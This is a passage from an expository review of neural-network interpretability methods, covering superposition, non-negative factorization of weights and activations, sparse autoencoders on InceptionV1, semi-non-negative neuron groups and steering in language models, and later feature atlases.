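Almost none of these tests can be run on a neuron group from one photograph, because the group doesn't exist in the next photograph. Olah and colleagues wanted falsifiable claims, and thought that someone who understands a circuit should be able to predict the effect of editing its weights. They accepted that such claims cover much less than the behaviour of a whole network, which the atlas had tried to show. They based their statement that neurons are typically understandable on "thousands of hours" of study, but gave no count of successes and failures.

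They also described the main obstacle to working with neurons. If a neuron with five meanings connects to another with five, a single weight stands for 25 possible connections. The mixing didn't look accidental, because mixed4c has a car neuron, which detects windows above wheels, and the next layer spreads its signal over several neurons that mostly detect dogs. They called this superposition and suggested that it saves neurons. A layer with n channels has room for only n perpendicular directions but exponentially many nearly perpendicular ones, so it can store more features than it has neurons, as long as the features sharing neurons, such as cars and dogs, rarely appear together. They hoped that someone might eventually "unfold" a network into pure features.

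If superposition is common, a complete list of neurons is not a complete list of features. So although *Zoom In* recommended studying neurons, it also gave a reason to abandon the neuron as the basic unit.

### Factorizing weights, and three reasons not to

In *Visualizing Weights* (2021), Voss, Cammarata and colleagues, including Olah, applied non-negative factorization to weights instead of activations. The weights from the previous layer to one neuron form a table with a row for each relative position and a column for each input channel, laid out like the table of activations for a photograph. As before, each factor consists of a list of channel weights, which feature visualization can draw, and a small map over those positions. They presented this as the counterpart of the 2018 neuron groups.

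It worked well on six high-low frequency detectors. These neurons look for fine texture on one side and smooth areas on the other, which helps to find the edge of an object in front of a blurred background. Schubert factorized the weights, both excitatory and inhibitory, that connect the six to conv2d2, an early convolutional layer. Two factors, one for high frequencies and one for low, explained much of what all six do, with the two arranged in a different pattern for each detector. Each factor combines several neurons:

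| Factor | Weights of its five largest neurons |
|---|---|
| High frequency | 0.93, 0.73, 0.66, 0.59, 0.55 |
| Low frequency | 0.44, 0.41, 0.38, 0.36, 0.34 |

The fifth neuron's weight is 59 per cent of the first's in the high-frequency factor and 77 per cent in the low-frequency factor. Both factors combine several neurons, whereas the CoinRun directions had nearly all their weight on one channel.

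Even so, Voss and colleagues mostly described neurons by their largest individual weights, and they gave three reasons for caution about factors. One is that a factor can also be polysemantic. For example, a boundary detector responds to fine texture beside smooth areas in either order, and the basic method puts detectors for both orders into one component. One would hope to avoid such mixtures by using factors instead of neurons.

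Neuron groups also don't line up with the activation function. If a group weights two channels equally, and the channels' inputs before the ReLU are x and y, the group's strength is proportional to ReLU(x) + ReLU(y). Inputs of 3 and −3 make this sum 3, and inputs of 0 and 0 make it 0, although both pairs add up to 0. So a group's combined input doesn't determine its strength, whereas a neuron's input determines its activation. Anyone tracing a calculation through groups has to go back to the channels at every layer.

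The remaining reason is that factoring describes each neuron in its own basis. If one neuron's weights factor into "wheel and window" and "fur", and its neighbour's into "wheel and tail light" and "snout", comparing the two means converting the factors back into neurons. The 2018 groups had the same problem across photographs, because each photograph had its own groups.

These objections to working with factors are not evidence that the network computes in neurons. They apply less to the high-low frequency detectors because one factorization served the whole family. Voss and colleagues also reported that a very small number of components often explain much of the variation in the weights, but gave no figures.

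### A dictionary for the whole layer

Sparse autoencoders take that idea further, with a single set of directions for every input a layer receives. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) gives the usual form. For an activation vector h, the network calculates

$$f = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,h + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat h = W_{\text{dec}}\,f + b_{\text{dec}}$$

Here σ is a simple non-linear function such as ReLU, and f lists how strongly each feature is present, with no negative entries. Each column of the matrix W_dec is a feature's direction, the counterpart of one neuron group's channel weights. Training makes ĥ close to h while keeping most of f at zero. One way to get these zeros, according to *Position* (2025), is to add a penalty proportional to the sum of the strengths (an L1 penalty). Another is to keep only the K largest strengths and set the rest to zero.

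Sparse autoencoders, like non-negative factorization of a photograph, write activation vectors as sums of directions with non-negative strengths. But an autoencoder uses the same directions for every photograph, and its encoder calculates the strengths for a new one without solving an optimization problem. It also has far more directions than the layer has channels, so a layer in superposition can have a direction for each feature. For mixed4d, a dictionary 16 times as large as the layer would have 8,448 directions, compared with six groups for the photograph of the dog and the cat. Only a few directions are active at once, and this constraint favors some directions over others.

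Suppose that a layer has two channels and the dictionary has three directions of length 1: (1, 0) for ears, (0, 1) for wheels and (0.71, 0.71) for water. The activation vector (2, 2) could be 2 of ears plus 2 of wheels, or 2.83 of water. Both sums are exact, so the squared error is zero for both, but the L1 penalty is 4 for the first and 2.83 for the second. Training therefore favours water, which is wrong if the photograph has an ear in front of a wheel. So the method relies on the same condition as superposition, that unrelated features seldom occur together.

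The change has drawbacks for a reader. There are 8,448 directions to go through instead of 528 channels, and any one photograph still activates many directions. Training can also leave much of the dictionary unused. Bozoukov (introduced below) notes that only 12 million of the 34 million features in one autoencoder ever became active.

### Back to InceptionV1

In *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, Gorton (2024) applied sparse autoencoders to the network that the Distill articles had studied. Gorton trained one for each of five early layers, with two to eight times as many directions as channels. The training data came from ten positions in each ImageNet photograph, with strongly activated positions more likely to be sampled.

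The curve detectors of mixed3b left gaps in the orientations they covered, although in the circuits series they had seemed to cover them all. Gorton measured how neurons and learned features responded to artificial curves of many orientations and sizes. Some features matched the known curve detectors, and others responded to orientations that no neuron covered. This is good evidence that features can exist without a neuron of their own, because the test used controlled images and the gaps were known in advance.

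Gorton also decomposed neurons with mixed responses. Neuron 376 of mixed3b, which detects boundaries with fur on one side, split into a general boundary detector and one specific to fur. Neuron 359, which responds to curves in two very different orientations, split into two single-curve features and a third that still responded to both curves. When Gorton raised the L1 penalty, the third feature's maximum activation fell and those of the single-curve features rose. This suggests that the double-curve feature is an artefact, but it also shows that the features the method finds depend on the penalty, much as neuron groups depend on the number of groups chosen.

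Gorton presented the paper as a very early report made up of examples and did not systematically defend the general trend. The main mixed3b results came from only one of the layer's parallel branches. Later experiments on the whole layer showed that many features spread across branches, so some probably remain hidden in the original results.

In *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders*, Bozoukov (2025) later trained autoencoders on each whole layer from mixed4a to mixed4e. They had 16 times as many directions as the layer had channels, with 32 active at a time. Bozoukov found that the features concentrated in one branch often represented animals. In mixed4b these were animals in particular poses, and in mixed4d and mixed4e they were mostly particular species. To save computing time, Bozoukov trained on only the ten strongest vectors in each photograph,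 since most vectors come from backgrounds. The autoencoders may therefore describe backgrounds poorly, although the class atlases of 2019 had shown that backgrounds can count as evidence for a class.

A shared dictionary also removes the objection about separate bases, because once two layers have dictionaries, everyone can use the same weight between any two of their features. But *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* reports that the largest weights are not always the ones that matter. The researchers trained a one-layer language model and wrote out all the weights between its input tokens (words or parts of words), positions, learned features and outputs, which turned 2.9 million parameters into about 331 million weights. The largest weight from the token "IN" promotes "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training text. Removing the least effective 70 per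 cent of the weights raised the model's loss by only 0.01 nats (a unit of prediction error). The researchers say that weights between features are still generally easier to interpret than weights between neurons.

### Neuron groups in language models

In 2025, neuron groups came back in a form close to the 2018 one. In *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups*, Shafran, Geiger and Geva (2025) factorized the activations of neurons in language models' multilayer perceptrons (MLPs). Each layer has an MLP, and each MLP neuron adds a fixed vector, scaled by the neuron's activation, to the model's running representation of a token. Shafran and colleagues collected the activations in a table A, with a row for each token and a column for each neuron, and approximated it by SH as before.

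MLP activations can be negative, so they let H, the neuron weights, have either sign and required only the strengths S to be non-negative. This is semi-non-negative matrix factorization (SNMF). The solver alternates between two updates:

$$H \leftarrow (S^\top S+\lambda I)^{-1}S^\top A, \qquad S \leftarrow S\circ\sqrt{\frac{[AH^\top]_+ + S\,[HH^\top]_-}{[AH^\top]_- + S\,[HH^\top]_+}}$$

The first formula is ordinary least squares, with a small constant λ for stability. In the second, the subscripts + and − mark the sizes of the positive and negative parts. If nothing is negative, the second formula becomes Lee and Seung's multiplication rule with a square root over the ratio. At each training step, the researchers kept only the largest 1 per cent of neuron weights in each group by absolute value (5 per cent for GPT-2, a smaller model) and set the rest to zero. Each group is then a short list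 of neurons, and S records which tokens gave rise to it.

Shafran and colleagues used only 200 sentences as training text, ten for each of 20 concepts, all written by OpenAI's language model GPT-4o-mini. From these, they extracted 100 to 400 groups per layer in GPT-2 Small, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B.

#### Comparison with sparse autoencoders

They first tested whether each group detects what it seems to detect. GPT-4o-mini described the group from the text that activated it most. The researchers then generated five new sentences that fitted the description and five neutral ones, and measured the cosine between the group and the activations at each token. The score is the logarithm of the average highest cosine for the fitting sentences divided by that for the neutral ones, so zero means no difference. More than three quarters of the groups scored above zero. In Llama, the average score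 was 2.99 in the first layer and 0.48 in the last. If the logarithm is natural, these correspond to ratios of about 20 and 1.6.

These scores were about as good as those of large public sparse autoencoders, and better than those of autoencoders trained on the same 200 sentences with the same number of features. The second comparison is not entirely fair, because sparse autoencoders are designed for large dictionaries and a lot of data. The researchers report that theirs were unstable at this size, even after they trained 252 of them to find good settings.

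The second test was steering. The researchers gave a model the words "I think that", amplified one group, and let the model continue. They generated eight continuations for each combination of seven strengths and two signs, or 112 per group. GPT-4o-mini gave each continuation two separate grades from 0 to 2, one for how well it expressed the concept and one for fluency. The combined score is the harmonic mean of the two grades, which is low if either grade is low. For example, grades of 2 and 0.2 give a score of 0.36.

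SNMF groups beat both kinds of sparse autoencoder in every layer tested, and often matched or beat difference-in-means. Difference-in-means subtracts the average activations for neutral sentences from those for sentences about a concept, so it requires choosing the concept in advance. This is the strongest result for neuron groups so far, because the groups change what the model does and were compared with strong baselines. But the absolute scores are modest. In Llama, the combined score averaged between 0.10 and 0.45 in the five layers tested, out of a possible 2. Each feature's score was the best of its 14 settings, which inflates the scores of every method.

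#### Neurons shared between groups

In the invented layer from earlier sections, the dark-shape channel belonged to both the ear group and the wheel group. Shafran and colleagues found something similar for the days of the week. The groups for the seven days share a core set of neurons, and each day also has neurons of its own. They amplified the two kinds of neuron separately in GPT-2 Large and measured the change in the logits for the names of the days:

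| Neurons amplified | Change for their own day | Range of changes for the other days |
|---|---|---|
| Shared by all seven days | +4.7 to +6.0 (all days) | – |
| Monday only | +2.0 | −1.2 to −0.1 |
| Tuesday only | +0.5 | −3.3 to −2.2 |
| Wednesday only | +2.5 | −4.3 to −2.7 |
| Thursday only | +4.5 | −1.7 to +0.6 |
| Friday only | +1.3 | −2.9 to −1.6 |
| Saturday only | +2.4 | −0.7 to +0.7 |
| Sunday only | +2.6 | −2.0 to −0.4 |

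The shared neurons raise the model's output for every day, and each day's own neurons raise that day most. Tuesday's neurons do this mainly by lowering the other days. The dog and cat groups were never tested this way, and the result supports the idea that the model builds a specific concept by adding neurons to those for a general one.

The researchers also factorized the groups themselves into fewer, broader groups. A broad group should promote the same words as the narrower groups it combines. In Llama, it covered 46 per cent of those words on average, compared with 5 per cent for randomly paired groups. In Gemma, it covered 37 per cent, compared with none. They call this strong evidence that the hierarchy belongs to the model and is not an artefact of the factorization. The overlap is clearly better than chance, but the broad groups miss more than half of the narrower groups' words.

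#### Limits

Shafran and colleagues tested at most 500 groups at a time, and say that scaling to thousands would need more engineering. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, describes the method as competitive with sparse autoencoders in small tests but notes that systematic large-scale comparisons remain limited. A layer may well contain many thousands of features, so the results don't yet show that groups can replace a dictionary.

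GPT-4o-mini wrote the training sentences, described the groups and graded the steering, so anything it tends to miss could affect every stage. The researchers found a rank correlation of 0.8 between its grades and human judgements on 50 examples. Three ways of starting the solver gave similar scores but, as with CRAFT, this doesn't establish that the runs found the same groups.

### Later maps

Several recent studies map learned features, combining the atlas's overview with directions that can be added together. Bozoukov used UMAP to arrange the feature directions associated with one branch of mixed4b and mixed4c. In both layers, the animal features formed a ring around the others. This is the closest successor to the 2019 atlas of the same layer, but each point is a learned direction instead of an averaged activation vector, so no cell can contain a false mixture of ears and wheels. It is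 unclear whether the rings mean anything, since UMAP can produce shapes that don't exist in the original space. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), which maps the features of models that detect signs of suicidal thinking in text, uses UMAP only for exploration, not to define the features.

*NeuroCogMap Reveals Cognitive Organization of Large Language Models* (2026) builds another map by clustering, a method Carter's team had rejected because the pictures looked worse. It groups sparse autoencoder features into "parcels" according to which sentences activate them and which layers they come from. For Gemma-2-2B, the researchers considered between 10 and 300 parcels, after discarding features that fired on fewer than about 3 per cent of samples. This makes the clusters steadier but excludes rare features, as the 2019 atlas notebook did when it left sparsely filled cells blank.

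A third project addresses the complaint that atlases of two models can't be compared. *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (2026) describes a single dictionary trained on several models at once. This atlas is a numbered list of features rather than a picture. On a given text, each feature has the same strength for every model, but each model has its own direction for it. To add a new model, the researchers freeze the dictionary and fit only that model's directions. They also report how much of the new model's activations the dictionary fails to reconstruct. That remainder matters because the dictionary has no place for a feature that none of the original models had, just as the groups from the dog's photograph had no place for water.

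### Forerunner or summary

The Distill work arguably anticipated dictionary learning. The 2018 article visualized directions as well as neurons, split activations into sums of directions, and described finding "globally" meaningful directions as the more useful goal. The 2019 article called for a factorization that would recover how activations combine, and *Zoom In* described superposition and expressed hope that it could be undone. Olah and Carter, who worked on both articles, also co-wrote *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), which applied sparse autoencoders to a language model.

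The method itself came from other work. Gorton traces sparse autoencoders to dictionary learning and cites Olshausen and Field's work on sparse codes with more directions than inputs, published in 1997, two decades before the Distill articles. Shafran and colleagues' account of earlier uses of non-negative factorization on neural networks doesn't mention the 2018 article either.

The aims also differed. Olah and his co-authors grouped neurons mainly to shorten the list for a reader, while researchers use sparse autoencoders to get a longer list of units, hoping that each will mean one thing. The more modest reading of the 2018 groups therefore fits better. They summarized one photograph for a human reader, and nobody involved claimed that the network used them as units. The Distill work anticipated sparse autoencoders more through the questions raised in the later articles and the habit of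 treating a direction as something one could look at.

To help decide how close neuron groups are to sparse autoencoder features, a researcher could train a sparse autoencoder on mixed4d and try to write each of the six groups from the dog and cat photograph as a sum of its features. If a handful of features were enough for each group, the groups would be coarse versions of those features, but if each group needed hundreds, the groups would be little more than summaries of that photograph.
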